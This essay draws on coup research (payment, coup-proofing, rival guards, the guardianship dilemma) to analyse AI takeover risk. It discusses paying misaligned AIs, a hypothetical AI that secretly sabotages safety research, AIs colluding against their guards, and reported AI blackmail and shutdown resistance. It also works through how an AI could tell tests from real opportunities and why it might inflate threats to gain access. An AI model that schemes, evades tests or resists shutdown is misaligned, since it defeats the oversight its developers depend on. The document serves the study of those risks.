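| 50% | 60% | $179 |
| 50% | 51% | $393 |
| 50% | 49% | no amount is enough |
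| 90% | 95% | $294 |
| 99% | 95% | no amount is enough |

Trust matters far more than the size of the offer. Raising the AI's confidence in the promise from 51 to 60 percent more than halves the offer needed to keep it from rebelling. At 49 percent, even an offer of the whole universe is worth only 0.49 to the AI, less than the 0.5 it expects from rebelling.

The last row shows why payment fails against an AI that is almost certain to succeed. People would have to convince it that they were even more certain to pay. Risk aversion does not help here, because such a takeover carries almost no risk. Forethought's proposal is for less powerful AIs, including those still in training. Such an AI might suspect that an apparent opportunity to take over was a test.

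Promises of small payments are also easier to believe. A company can build a record of paying a few cents a day, and an AI can see that keeping the promise costs the company very little. Forethought compares the payments to a dictator giving his generals expensive wine. The generals already command troops, so the wine adds almost nothing to their ability to carry out a coup, but it may reduce their desire for one.

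If each copy of an AI cares as much about money paid to the other copies as about its own, one salary will keep them all loyal, but if each cares only about its own, the company has to pay every copy. Forethought recommends paying every copy in either case, since 10 cents a day is far less than a copy's work would be worth.

The AI's level of risk aversion doesn't have to be set precisely for the proposal to work. If the 0.01 in the formula were 10,000 times smaller, the price would rise to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be reasonable for an extremely capable AI. Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because an AI that got almost everything it wanted from $10 would rather try to steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success than accept a 51 percent chance of $394.

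### Can developers make an AI risk-averse?

Training the AI to be risk-averse may be the weakest step. Critics point out that developers don't know how to reliably give an AI any particular set of preferences. If they could make it risk-averse, perhaps they could also make it want what people want, and then they wouldn't need to pay it. Forethought's researchers reply that risk aversion is an easier target, because a wide range of attitudes to risk would be good enough and evaluators can easily tell whether an AI chose the safer option.

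They also argue that the training would affect the AI's underlying goals. An AI that only wants to make paperclips, and values each one equally, will be risk-neutral about money if it understands what money can buy and acts sensibly. To make it risk-averse, training has to change its goals, its understanding or how sensibly it acts. Changing either of the last two would hurt its performance on other tasks, so they expect its goals to change.

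But an AI that knows it is in training could choose the sure $40 over an even chance of $100 because it expects the trainers to reward that answer, and still be willing to gamble when the universe is at stake. Alex behaves this way in Cotra's scenario. Tests with small sums might not distinguish such an AI from one that would also refuse the larger gamble, and nobody can run an honest test in which the prize is the universe.

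### Deals with early misaligned AIs

A weak enough AI might accept a smaller payment even if it isn't risk-averse. Redwood Research focuses on AIs with no more than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future, whether by themselves or through a successor. A risk-neutral AI that had a 1 percent chance of gaining control, and was 50 percent confident of being paid, would need an offer of just over 2 percent of the resources at stake, which is still an enormous amount. The risk-averse AI from the previous example would accept a little over $2.

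They illustrate the opportunity with a story set in 2028, in which a misaligned AI called CoCo-Q does most of a company's software engineering. It would like to take over but knows it would fail, so it mostly works as instructed but occasionally sabotages safety research. The company never learns that it is misaligned. Nine months later the company deploys a stronger misaligned model, CoCo-R, which eventually brings about a takeover. CoCo-Q gains nothing from this unless CoCo-R shares its goals or chooses to reward it.

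CoCo-Q and the company might both have done better by making a deal. The company could have paid CoCo-Q to demonstrate that it was misaligned, point out security flaws and stop sabotaging safety research. Redwood Research describes this as a contest for an ally, in which people have an advantage over the later AI because they already exist and can negotiate openly.

Each side would have trouble trusting the other. Once CoCo-Q had admitted that it was misaligned, the company could retrain it and pay nothing. Redwood Research draws on the political scientist James Fearon's work on why rational opponents fight wars that leave both worse off. The main reasons he identified were private information, commitment problems and goods that can't be divided, and the first two clearly apply here. An AI has a reason to hide its abilities and goals until it is sure that people won't use the information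 against it, and it may not remember the negotiation afterwards.

The company could make its promise more believable by donating money to an independent foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. The trustees would hold most of the money until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI would then have to trust the foundation rather than the company that planned to replace it. Delaying the payment would also give the AI a reason to want people to stay in control. The arrangement helps only if the AI cares about what happens after it is replaced and expects the foundation to survive until the money is paid out.

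An AI's admission that it is misaligned may not change what a company does. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* warns that it might not convince sceptics, and suggests paying the AI more if it can provide compelling evidence. Paying for confessions might also lead an AI to make false ones. Forethought's version of the deal avoids part of this problem by giving the AI money first and watching what it buys. If it buys paperclips, for example, it has revealed a goal its developers didn't intend.

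Some people who work on AI safety would prefer AIs that are willing to gamble. An AI that attempted a takeover at very poor odds would probably fail, and its attempt might alarm the world more than any confession could. A cautious AI might refuse every deal and leave the takeover to its successors. People who favour paying AIs reply that an AI needs some real chance of success before it will try. They add that the attempts that came closest to working would be the most convincing, so letting one run long enough to persuade sceptics would increase the risk that it succeeded.

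## Coup-proofing: dividing and weakening the armed forces

Pay and promises work only if officers believe them, and they do little to restrain an officer who is almost certain to win. Rulers who fear a coup therefore also try to make one harder. They split the armed forces, put relatives in command near the palace and set several agencies to watch the officers. These measures mostly lower p, the chance of success. Some also change how much officers want a coup, sometimes increasing it.

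### How Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected their rulers

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) counts 55 coup attempts in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, about half of them successful. Syria alone had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Then Hafez al-Asad took power, and he was still president when Quinlivan wrote. Saddam Hussein, president of Iraq since 1979, was also still in power, despite having since lost a major war.

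Quinlivan found that both regimes, along with Saudi Arabia's, relied on the same five things: trusted relatives or ethnic groups in the posts that matter most in a coup, a second army, several overlapping security agencies, good technical training for regular officers, and enough money to pay for it all. Other rulers also rotate officers between posts or restrict communication between units. These measures affect the wish to attempt a coup and its chance of success differently:

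| Measure | The wish to attempt a coup | The chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives or a trusted group in key posts | Weaker among the group, often stronger among everyone else | Lower, because plotters can't easily win over the units near the ruler |
| A second army | Stronger if regular officers resent it | Lower, because somebody will probably fight back |
| Overlapping security agencies | Little direct effect | Lower, because plots come to light early |
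| Technical training | Weaker if officers see the risks more clearly | Probably higher |
| Rotation | Stronger if officers dislike the moves | Lower, because officers have less time to build a following |
| Restricted communication | Little direct effect | Lower, because units can't easily act together |

Trusted groups are usually too small to fill an army. Asad's religious minority, the Alawites, made up about 12 percent of Syrians. Quinlivan calculates that if all Alawite men in their twenties and thirties had joined the security forces, they would have numbered 13.7 per 1,000 Syrians. That is plenty for ordinary policing (the United States had slightly more than 2 police officers per 1,000 people), but too few to fight a large foreign war as well. The ruler therefore has to arm people he doesn't trust, and he needs a second army to protect him from them.

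The second army only has to be strong enough to fight disloyal units near the palace, not to win a civil war. It should take its orders from the ruler rather than the defence ministry. The Saudi National Guard, for instance, recruits from tribes that stayed loyal to the kingdom's founder during a revolt in 1929, and has major garrisons between the capital and the regular army.

Syria's second army nearly caused a coup itself. Asad had created the Defense Companies to protect his government and put his brother Rifaat in command. When Asad fell seriously ill in late 1983, he began to suspect that Rifaat wanted to replace him. By then Rifaat had four brigades, the largest force in Damascus. Asad brought in other special units, and the two sides confronted each other in the capital for more than a month, until the brothers met and Rifaat backed down. Asad survived because he had other units to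 use against the force he had created to protect his government.

In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, Iraq's only security chief, almost overthrew the government. His plot was badly organised and had little political support, but nobody was in a position to watch him. Iraq's rulers learned the value of having several security agencies, and the agencies multiplied afterwards. Quinlivan compares the arrangement to a market with many sellers and one buyer, because each agency has to show the ruler that it is both loyal and useful.

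Technical training is the most surprising item on Quinlivan's list. He argues that well-trained officers understand how much force a coup would need, so they try to recruit more units and are more likely to get caught. That may be true of cautious officers, but training also makes officers better at fighting the ruler's guards. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) models the relationship between rulers and generals, and assumes that a more competent general is more likely to succeed in a coup.

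These three regimes can't show how well coup-proofing works in general, because Quinlivan chose them for having survived. (An American-led invasion eventually removed Saddam Hussein, and rebels drove out Asad's son, so neither regime fell to a coup.) To find out whether the measures work, researchers have to include rulers who used them and still fell to coups.

### Does a rival force prevent coups?

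The best evidence concerns counterbalancing, or keeping armed forces that are outside the regular army's command and able to fight the army. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) found that counterbalancing makes a coup attempt less likely to succeed, using new data on many countries' security forces over time and 16 case studies.

De Bruin also tested two explanations for this. A second force might make it harder for plotters to coordinate, since they have to win over people in a separate organisation, or it might give some soldiers a reason to resist. The evidence mainly supported the second explanation. A presidential guard's officers may owe their rank and pay to the ruler, and may expect a new government to disband them. They therefore have more to lose from a successful coup than an ordinary army officer, who can often keep his job by joining the winners.

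Most officers wait to see who is winning, so if a few units are sure to fight, plotters can't easily persuade everyone else that the coup has already succeeded. *Coup-proofing* (Jin, 2024) reports that forces such as the interior ministry's troops and the national gendarmerie played a crucial part in stopping a lieutenant's coup attempt in Gabon in 2019.

Jin reports that De Bruin found no evidence that counterbalancing prevents coup attempts, even though it makes them less likely to succeed. According to Hamilton College's *De Bruin Presents on Coups and Civil War*, an early conference paper by De Bruin found that counterbalancing "frequently backfires" by provoking coups, although those coups are also more likely to fail. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin (2020) says more cautiously that resentment in the regular army can provoke new attempts.

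Other researchers have reached different results, partly because they measure counterbalancing differently. For example, according to Jin, Powell found in the 2012 article *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* that countries with paramilitary forces had fewer coup attempts and that a smaller share of them succeeded. But the effective number of ground combat forces had no significant relationship with the number of attempts or the share that succeeded.

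An "effective number" usually weights forces by size. If sᵢ is each force's share of all the soldiers, the effective number is

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …).

Two equal forces give N = 1 / (0.25 + 0.25), or 2. An army of 90,000 with a presidential guard of 10,000 gives 1 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2, which is close to the value of 1 for an army with no guard. A measure like this could give too little weight to the forces that matter most, because those 10,000 soldiers may be the only ones near the palace when a coup begins.

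Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, re-examined an earlier finding that coup-proofing had no effect. They found a turning point in coup risk at two equally strong forces. Jin writes that the risk rises both before and after that point, but this must be a slip, because then it would not be a turning point. The sensible reading is that the risk falls as a country moves from one dominant force towards two equal ones, and rises again if it adds more. Perhaps two equal forces can each stop the other, whereas several smaller ones give plotters more possible allies.

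None of these comparisons isolates the effect of counterbalancing. Rulers who already expect a coup have the most reason to divide their armies, so counterbalancing could appear alongside coup attempts without causing them. If rulers instead wait until they feel safe, as Sudduth argues they do with purges, counterbalancing would look more effective at preventing coups than it is.

*The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that although coups became rarer in the region, officers did not necessarily become less inclined overall to attempt them. Coup-proofing ended the rapid series of coups and gave rulers more years in office, but the danger remained during those years. Many officers may therefore still want to overthrow the government during a long period without coups.

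### How a new guard can provoke a coup

The break-even formula helps explain why a measure that lowers the chance of success may not reduce the number of attempts. The colonel in the earlier examples needs a 60 percent chance of success, so he stays loyal if his chance is only 55 percent.

The ruler now announces a new presidential guard, which will take money and influence from the regular army. If this lowers the value of the colonel's career from 20 to −20, his threshold falls to 40 percent. What he does depends on how far the guard has lowered his chance of success:

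| Stage | Chance the colonel needs | Chance he has | Does he attempt a coup? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 60% | 55% | No |
| The ruler has announced the guard, but it can't yet fight | 40% | 55% | Yes |
| The guard is ready but weak | 40% | 45% | Yes |
| The guard is ready and strong | 40% | 30% | No |

As De Bruin's research describes, a weak guard provokes a coup that would not otherwise have happened, but makes that coup less likely to succeed. The most dangerous time is after the guard is announced but before it can fight, because the colonel already faces a worse future and his chance of winning has not yet fallen. Announcing a purge before it takes effect creates a similar danger.

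A ruler would therefore do best to create the guard when the army can't respond. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how a failed coup affects a dictator's ability to divide his forces.

Albrecht and Eibl (2018) studied coups in the Middle East and North Africa and found that the best way to prevent one depends on whether senior officers or lower-ranking combat officers are behind it. A new guard unit in the capital may reduce a general's influence, but it does nothing to improve conditions at the front, which may matter more to a captain than influence.

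### What a divided army costs

The more a ruler arranges his forces to fight one another, the less useful they are against anyone else. Before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred modern Soviet T-62 tanks. Egypt gave them to the units that led its attack, while Syria gave them to the Republican Guard and to armoured divisions that it held back, so its first assault used older equipment. Most of Syria's T-62s fought later, in desperate attempts to break through.

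Divided command causes problems too. Quinlivan cites an interview in which Iraq's former chief of staff said that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

*Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (Pilster and Böhmelt 2011) argues that coup-proofing generally makes armies perform worse in battle. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) explains how this can happen. When rulers fear their own officers, they promote for loyalty, limit realistic training and keep commanders from talking to one another, all of which make it harder for an army to fight.

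The guards may also be unavailable when the country needs them. Powell (2017) argues that coup-proofing affects the risk of civil conflict mainly when the ruler fears a coup, because he is then reluctant to send his best-protected units away from the capital. This reluctance helps rebels in distant provinces.

A ruler who faces defeat may have to give up some of this protection. When Iraq went to war with Iran in 1980, its Republican Guard was roughly one large brigade whose job was to stop coups. Later in the war, Saddam Hussein needed it to win battles, and it grew to 28 brigades. That was far too many to fill with men from his home town, so the Guard drafted college students and took competent officers from the regular army. After the Gulf War, he formed the Special Republican Guard, partly to protect himself from the original Guard.

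### The guardianship dilemma

Saddam faced an old problem that political scientists call the guardianship dilemma: a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. On the traditional view, the dilemma is worst when a country faces a serious enemy, because the ruler then has to build the strongest army.

McMahon and Slantchev dispute this. A general who overthrows the ruler inherits her enemies. If they are likely to defeat him, her position isn't worth much, and he may prefer to stay loyal.

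Their model makes the argument precise. Let m be the army's resources and θ the general's competence, and let the ruler's own guards have a strength of 1. A coup succeeds with probability θm / (θm + 1). Whoever commands the army afterwards has to face an outside threat of strength T, and the army wins with probability

v = θm / (θm + T).

Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, his present position is worth b, and he gets nothing if either the ruler or the enemy defeats him. Attempting a coup costs him c, whether or not it succeeds. A loyal general can expect bv, and a successful plotter can expect v. In the extended break-even formula, S is therefore bv, W is v, F is 0 and the cost c takes the place of inhibition, so he attempts a coup only if his chance is above

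(bv + c) / v = b + c/v.

As the enemy becomes stronger, v falls and the threshold rises. Suppose that the army is four times as strong as the ruler's guards (θm = 4), so a coup has an 80 percent chance of success. Let b be 0.3 and c be 0.1:

| Strength of the outside threat | Army's chance of beating it | Chance of success the general needs | Does he attempt a coup at 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 43% | Yes |
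| 4 | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| 16 | 20% | 80% | Indifferent |
| 36 | 10% | above 100% | No |

This result depends on the coup having a cost, c. If c were zero, the threshold would be b however strong the enemy was, because the threat reduces the value of loyalty and the value of ruling in the same proportion.

In the model, a ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always give the general few enough resources to keep him loyal, so no coups occur. Coups become possible when the general knows more about the threat than she does. Suppose she believes the enemy is strong and pays for a large army, but the general knows the enemy is weak. He now has the means to overthrow her and little to fear from the enemy afterwards. If she keeps the army small instead, it will be loyal but may lose the war. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that the danger of a coup comes from uncertainty about threats rather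 than from the threats themselves.

They also argue that a ruler should appoint the most competent general available and give him fewer resources, rather than choose an incompetent general for safety. Competence and resources both raise a general's chance of success, but the ruler has to pay for resources.

McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies that support their view of threats. The studies found that coups are less likely while a country is at war or in a crisis. Belkin and Schofer found that a war in the past ten years made almost no difference, but we would not expect an enemy the army has already beaten to deter it from a coup.

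The model also assumes that a coup doesn't change the army's chance of beating the enemy. But plotters often claim that the ruler is losing the war and that they would win it. If the army has a 20 percent chance of winning under the ruler and the general thinks it would have a 40 percent chance under his own rule, his threshold is (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1) / 0.4, or 40 percent instead of 80 percent. A serious threat can therefore encourage a coup if officers blame the ruler for it.

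Paine (2022) raises a different objection in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*. An army can betray a ruler without staging a coup, by declining to defend him against a rebellion or a mass uprising. Quinlivan had written that an army threatens a regime through active opposition, not passivity. Paine argues that dictators have good reason to fear passivity, because a competent army often survives a change of regime intact and so has little reason to save the old one. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the general gets nothing if the outsiders win. Paine thinks this holds only if the outsiders are radical enough to threaten everyone in the regime, and that only such a threat makes a competent army loyal.

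Some regimes seem to have escaped the worst of the dilemma. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, point out that governments founded by victorious rebels tend to last a long time. Rebel leaders have to give their commanders real power to win, and after years of fighting together, leaders and commanders can believe each other's promises to share it. On this account, the ruler is safe despite a strong army because the commanders already have much of what a coup would bring them.

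### Niger, August 2026

Niger's presidential guard protected the country's military ruler, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, during the coup attempt in August 2026. But Tchiani's own rise to power shows why a ruler might fear such a guard. He commanded it under the previous president, Mohamed Bazoum, whom he overthrew in 2023.

allAfrica (2026) reports that shooting began in the capital, Niamey, at about one in the morning on 29 August. Mutinous soldiers attacked the presidential palace, the international airport, the neighbouring air base 101 and the state television station, which went off the air for a little over an hour. According to the defence minister, they also held some of their fellow soldiers captive at the base. State media blamed "hundreds of disaffected soldiers", as The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026) reports. Ben Hammou's analysis for allAfrica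 says they included soldiers from the front line in the south-west, where jihadists had inflicted some of the army's heaviest losses.

The presidential guard led the counter-attack. Africa Corps, a Russian paramilitary force with its headquarters inside the air base, fought alongside the guard and supported it with drones. Russia's ambassador confirmed that Niger had asked for help. The loyal forces retook the base by early evening. Several mutineers died, and the authorities arrested dozens of people.

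This fits De Bruin's explanation well. The guard protected a ruler who had come from its own ranks, and the Russians had a headquarters to defend as well as an ally, so both had reasons to resist that many regular soldiers lacked. The guard did not deter the attempt, which is also consistent with De Bruin's results.

One case can't show much more than that. Nobody knows whether the guard would have won without the Russians, or whether the mutineers would have won over more of the army if both forces had stayed in barracks. The mutineers' aims are also uncertain. Powell and Thyne list the event as a coup attempt, but in the days afterwards the soldiers' demands were still unknown, and some observers thought they might have been protesting the war or their conditions.

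Niger's presidential guard removed one president and saved the next within about three years, so its strength alone did not determine which side it took. Foreign troops may be safer guards in one respect, because a Russian commander would struggle to become president of Niger. But he takes orders from Moscow, so a ruler who depends on Russian troops has to worry that Moscow will withdraw its support.

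### Using AIs to restrain AIs

A company might likewise use one powerful AI to restrain another, for example by having it check work that people can't understand. Carlsmith warns in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that the AIs might then be strong enough to take over together. This would be a larger version of the guardianship dilemma.

Carlsmith also observes that no single person could take over the world today without help, while some large groups may already be able to if they act together. He asks how much of our comfort with that depends on those people's good intentions and how much on other things, and whether those other things would also restrain AIs.

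De Bruin's research suggests that separate interests also matter. A presidential guard protects the ruler mainly because some of its members would lose from a coup, not because plotters can't reach them. Similarly, a second AI would be a much better guard if it expected to lose from a takeover by the first.

Suppose that complete control is worth 100 to a guard AI and its present position is worth 30. If it defends the people in charge, they keep control with a probability of 90 percent, so defending is worth 27. If it joins the other AI in return for half of everything, and the takeover has an 80 percent chance of success, joining is worth 0.8 × 50, or 40. It should join. (Failure is worth nothing to it in either case.)

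But the other AI could break its promise once it had won. If t is the probability that it would share, and the guard gets nothing otherwise, joining is worth 40t, which is more than the 27 from defending only when t is above about 68 percent. The commitment problem that makes it hard for people to bargain with an AI would help protect them here, because AIs that want different things would also struggle to trust each other. People could also offer the guard more. If its position were worth 60, defending would be worth 54, and the guard would refuse to join even if it trusted the other AI completely.

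None of this helps if the guard would be satisfied with the other AI's victory, as it might be if the two are copies with the same goals. The guard would then be more like another battalion of the same regiment than a rival army, and the other AI could get its cooperation without promising it a share.

Introducing a strong rival could also provoke an attempt. A colonel may resent a new guard, but an AI could have a reason to act first without any resentment. It would only have to expect much worse chances once the rival was running, and already have some chance of success and little to lose. The danger is smaller if developers put such rivals in place before they build an AI capable of a takeover.

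McMahon and Slantchev point out that generals often know more than rulers about foreign enemies. Similarly, an AI that defends a company's computers may know more than the staff about how dangerous a competitor's AI is. If the staff overestimate the danger, they may give their own AI more access than the job requires, so an AI that wanted the access would have a reason to encourage the mistake.

In the model, an outside threat makes a general more loyal only because a coup causes him some loss even if he wins. Fear of those competitors, which the AI would still have to face after overthrowing its developers, might therefore restrain it if a takeover caused it a similar loss or involved things it disliked. Otherwise, it would need the same chance of success however strong the competitors were.

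## Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Guards, purges, pay and punishment all have rough counterparts in AI, but a finding about officers carries over only if whatever causes it among officers is also present in AI. Some differences between officers and AIs affect several terms in the break-even formula at once, so they could undermine even a finding that seems to fit AI well.

### What an analogy needs to support a prediction

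Nobody has found an acceptable general rule for arguing by analogy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*. Counting similarities doesn't work, because some are irrelevant and others count against the conclusion. For example, microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembles Antarctica more closely today, but the added similarity is freezing cold, which makes life less likely.

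The philosopher Paul Bartha proposes two conditions instead. In the familiar case, the features that both cases share must be clearly connected to the feature we want to predict. There must also be no critical difference that would stop that connection from holding in the new case.

The philosopher Mary Hesse required the known similarities in an analogy to be causally connected to the predicted one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this too strict. In 1749, for example, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that metal points would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this one. But Franklin then proposed an experiment, and nobody can safely stage a real AI takeover to test a prediction about one. We therefore have more need than he did to know why a finding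 about coups holds among officers.

Poor countries have more coups, perhaps because their governments can't afford to keep the army loyal or divided. A company's poverty would not affect its AI in the same way, so we can learn little about AI from this finding. Officers who expect to be dismissed sometimes attempt a coup first, because they will soon lose their careers and their troops. Any actor that expects its chances to get worse has the same reason to act early, so this finding could apply to AI.

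Chin's comparison with Chile in 1973 relies mainly on similarities between the two stories. It helps readers picture an AI takeover, but it doesn't identify a cause we could use to predict when one would happen.

### A prize that nobody can take back

A successful coup gives its leaders control of one state, which other officers or a foreign army can take back. An AI takeover might be worldwide and permanent, which would make W, the value of success, far larger for an AI that cares about the distant future.

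The effect on the threshold depends on what a loyal AI would get. The next table starts from the colonel in earlier sections, whose failure is worth −100:

| Value of success | Threshold if loyalty is always worth 20 | Threshold if loyalty is worth a fifth of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 27% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 20% |

A vast prize makes almost any gamble worthwhile only if the AI would get almost none of it by staying loyal. An AI that could expect a fifth of the future by cooperating would need about a 20 percent chance of success for a takeover to be worthwhile. An AI whose wants are easily satisfied would hardly value the larger prize more than a smaller one.

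Success would also be harder for an AI, because an officer has to defeat only one government, while an AI would have to defeat or win over all of them, along with any AIs that defend them. Not every takeover would be permanent, either. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) notes that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes several meanings of human disempowerment, and that many of them could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. An AI that controlled one country for a few years would be much more like a coup leader.

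Permanence also limits what people can learn. Countries survive coups, so researchers have hundreds of successful ones to study. People might not be able to use the evidence from a permanent AI takeover, and until one happens, the observed success rate will be zero, however good the AIs' chances are. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance of success, there would be a 59 percent chance that the first five all failed, so five failures would be poor evidence that the sixth would fail too.

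### Goals that developers can change

A ruler can choose his officers, but their ambitions and beliefs have mostly formed before he meets them. Coup researchers therefore tend to treat officers' goals as given and study how circumstances affect what they do. An AI developer can also try to change the AI's goals, which could change how it values success, failure and loyalty, and what it refuses to do. Anthropic, for example, used extra training to make blackmail rarer under the same threat of shutdown, and the coup literature has no comparable case.

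The Ottoman sultans came closer than most rulers to manufacturing loyalty. They took boys from Christian families in the Balkans, converted them to Islam and raised them in barracks to serve in an elite corps, the Janissaries. For generations the corps was highly disciplined. But it gradually acquired wealth, privileges and ties to the capital, and later killed one reforming sultan and blocked another's reforms. Sultan Mahmud II destroyed it in 1826.

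Some writers on AI risk use the Janissaries as a warning about trusting powerful servants. The case suggests that people can become less loyal when their circumstances give them new interests. That is relevant to an AI that keeps learning while it works, or whose developers repeatedly retrain it for new jobs. It is less relevant to an AI whose goals stay fixed after training, and it is no evidence of whether training gave the AI the right goals.

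### Opportunities that may be tests

Developers can put copies of an AI in simulated situations as often as they like, so an AI that sees a chance to take over may not know whether it is real. A government can plant an informer in a coup plot, but it can't stage many convincing chances to seize the capital.

Let r be the probability that an apparent opportunity is real, and suppose that acting in a test costs the AI as much as a failed takeover. If a real attempt would succeed with probability p, the AI's overall chance is rp. With a break-even probability of t, it should act only if

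rp > t, or p > t / r.

An AI with a threshold of 30 percent would need a 60 percent chance of success if it thought half of such opportunities were tests. If it thought only one in a hundred was real, a takeover would not be worth attempting even if it were certain to succeed in a real opportunity.

This protection disappears if the AI learns to recognise tests reliably enough. Suppose one opportunity in a hundred is real, and the AI notices a detail that appears in 90 percent of real opportunities but only 1 percent of tests. The probability that an opportunity with that detail is real is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0099), or about 48 percent. The AI should then act if a real attempt would have at least a 63 percent chance of succeeding. If the same detail appeared in 5 percent of tests, the probability that the opportunity is real would be only 15 percent, and the AI should still hold back.

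Tests don't deter an AI that has nothing to lose, but they may expose it before it gets a real opportunity. A cautious AI is harder to judge, because if it passes every test, it might have no wish to take over or it might suspect that someone is watching.

### When success is almost certain

An officer planning a coup needs other people, and any of them might refuse, report him or desert. A sufficiently capable AI might not need anyone. Forethought warns that a person with millions of superintelligent AI systems could develop autonomous weapons without human workers who might report the project. An AI acting for itself could also do without such workers.

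No coup in the record offers a close parallel to an actor that needs no conspirators and is almost sure to win. This matters because most of the ways rulers restrain officers depend on the risk of failure. The next table shows how much a ruler would have to change one value to deter the colonel, who gets 100 from success, −100 from failure and 20 from loyalty:

| Colonel's chance of success | Failure would have to be worth | Or loyalty would have to be worth | Or his scruples would have to cost him |
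|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −167 | 40 | 20 |
| 90% | −700 | 80 | 60 |
| 99% | −7,900 | 98 | 78 |
| 99.9% | −79,900 | 99.8 | 79.8 |

Punishment soon stops deterring the colonel, because he hardly ever suffers it. A better life under the ruler can still restrain him, but only if it is almost as good as ruling. The scruples needed to stop him level off at 80, which is the difference in value between ruling and his present career.

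If an AI is almost certain to succeed, its decision to attempt a takeover depends almost entirely on what it wants and what it refuses to do. We can learn much more from coup research about the chances and consequences of failure than about either of these, so the research is least useful for the most powerful AIs. It is more useful for AIs that have some chance of taking over but could easily fail, or that still need help from people or other AIs.

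### Does the actor calculate?

The break-even formula assumes that an actor estimates his chances and compares outcomes. Officers do this imperfectly at best, as the repeated failures in Venezuela and the Soviet attempt of 1991 suggest. Such mistakes don't refute the formula, because it concerns what a plotter believes about his chances, but they make it hard to test. We can explain almost any failed coup by supposing that the plotters were too optimistic.

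The doubt is more fundamental for AI, because an AI may not weigh outcomes at all. Thorstad notes that many arguments about power-seeking assume AIs will pursue goals roughly as expected utility theory describes, and that this assumption may not be obvious.

In the experiments and incidents from 2025 and 2026 described earlier, the AIs' harmful actions show little sign of long-term plans to gain power. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to pass a test, and Claude's blackmail seems to have come largely from a gap in its training. Gemini 3.1 Pro's sabotage looks more like an AI acting on its own preference, but the model was not trying to take over.

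An AI focused on a task could still seize power if the task seemed to require it. It might do so at a time a patient plotter would consider foolish, and threats of punishment next year might not deter it. A mutiny over a specific demand may be a better comparison for such an AI than a coup.

The absence of long-term plans in these cases is only modest evidence against patient AIs, because a patient AI would try to avoid causing incidents. Researchers can learn more by changing an AI's incentives and observing how it behaves, as Palisade Research did in its shutdown tests. The results fit the formula, but a model imitating characters who fear death might have behaved the same way.

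### Other precedents and what they predict

Conquest is the best-developed alternative to the coup comparison. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three small forces that defeated much larger societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later he attacked the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about 1,000 men, captured important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

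Kokotajlo attributes these victories to the victors having better, but not enormously better, technology and cunning than their opponents. He infers that an AI might take over with fewer resources and a smaller advantage than people often assume, though he says the cases prove nothing about AI.

Critics attribute the victories in the Americas mostly to smallpox, which killed a large part of the population and helped start the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Albuquerque, and that it also struck Cortés's local allies. The dispute matters under Bartha's conditions because a cunning AI might repeat victories caused by cunning, while victories caused by disease are a precedent only for an AI that could start a pandemic.

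In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo reports that reading more history did not change his overall view. The cases are still weak evidence about how often small forces win, because he found Albuquerque by looking for another success like the first two and did not systematically count failed expeditions. Critics also point out that Europeans conquered little of Africa until the late nineteenth century.

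Cortés's timing fits the break-even formula surprisingly well. His expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor sent a force to arrest him, so turning back would have been dangerous. But he had never served the Aztecs, so we can't learn from his case when a trusted servant turns on the people he works for.

Other precedents suggest different patterns. British settlers in Australia took land from Aboriginal communities over many years rather than in a single attempt to seize power. Carthage's mercenaries rebelled after the city delayed and cut their pay. Chin's precedent for a gradual loss of control is the stock market crash of May 2010, when trading algorithms helped wipe out almost $1 trillion within half an hour. The algorithms had been spreading through the market for years, and none of them was trying to take it over.

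| Precedent | When to expect trouble | Main weakness as a guide to AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Military coup | When an insider's chance passes his threshold, or he is about to lose his post | Officers need allies and can't be sure of winning |
| Spanish conquests | Soon after a capable outsider arrives, even with few resources | The conquerors had no position of trust to protect |
| Colonisation of Australia | Gradually, with no decisive moment | Settlers came from a separate society |
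| Mercenary revolt | When pay fails or the employer loses control | The famous cases leave out mercenaries who stayed loyal |
| Crash of 2010 | When automated systems interact in unexpected ways | Nobody was trying to seize control |
| Employee disloyalty | Often, but mostly in small ways | Employees are rarely strong enough to replace their employers by force |

Carlsmith's example of ordinary employment is a useful check on the more dramatic cases. But employees may hold back because they are decent, well paid or afraid of arrest, and a powerful AI might be none of these.

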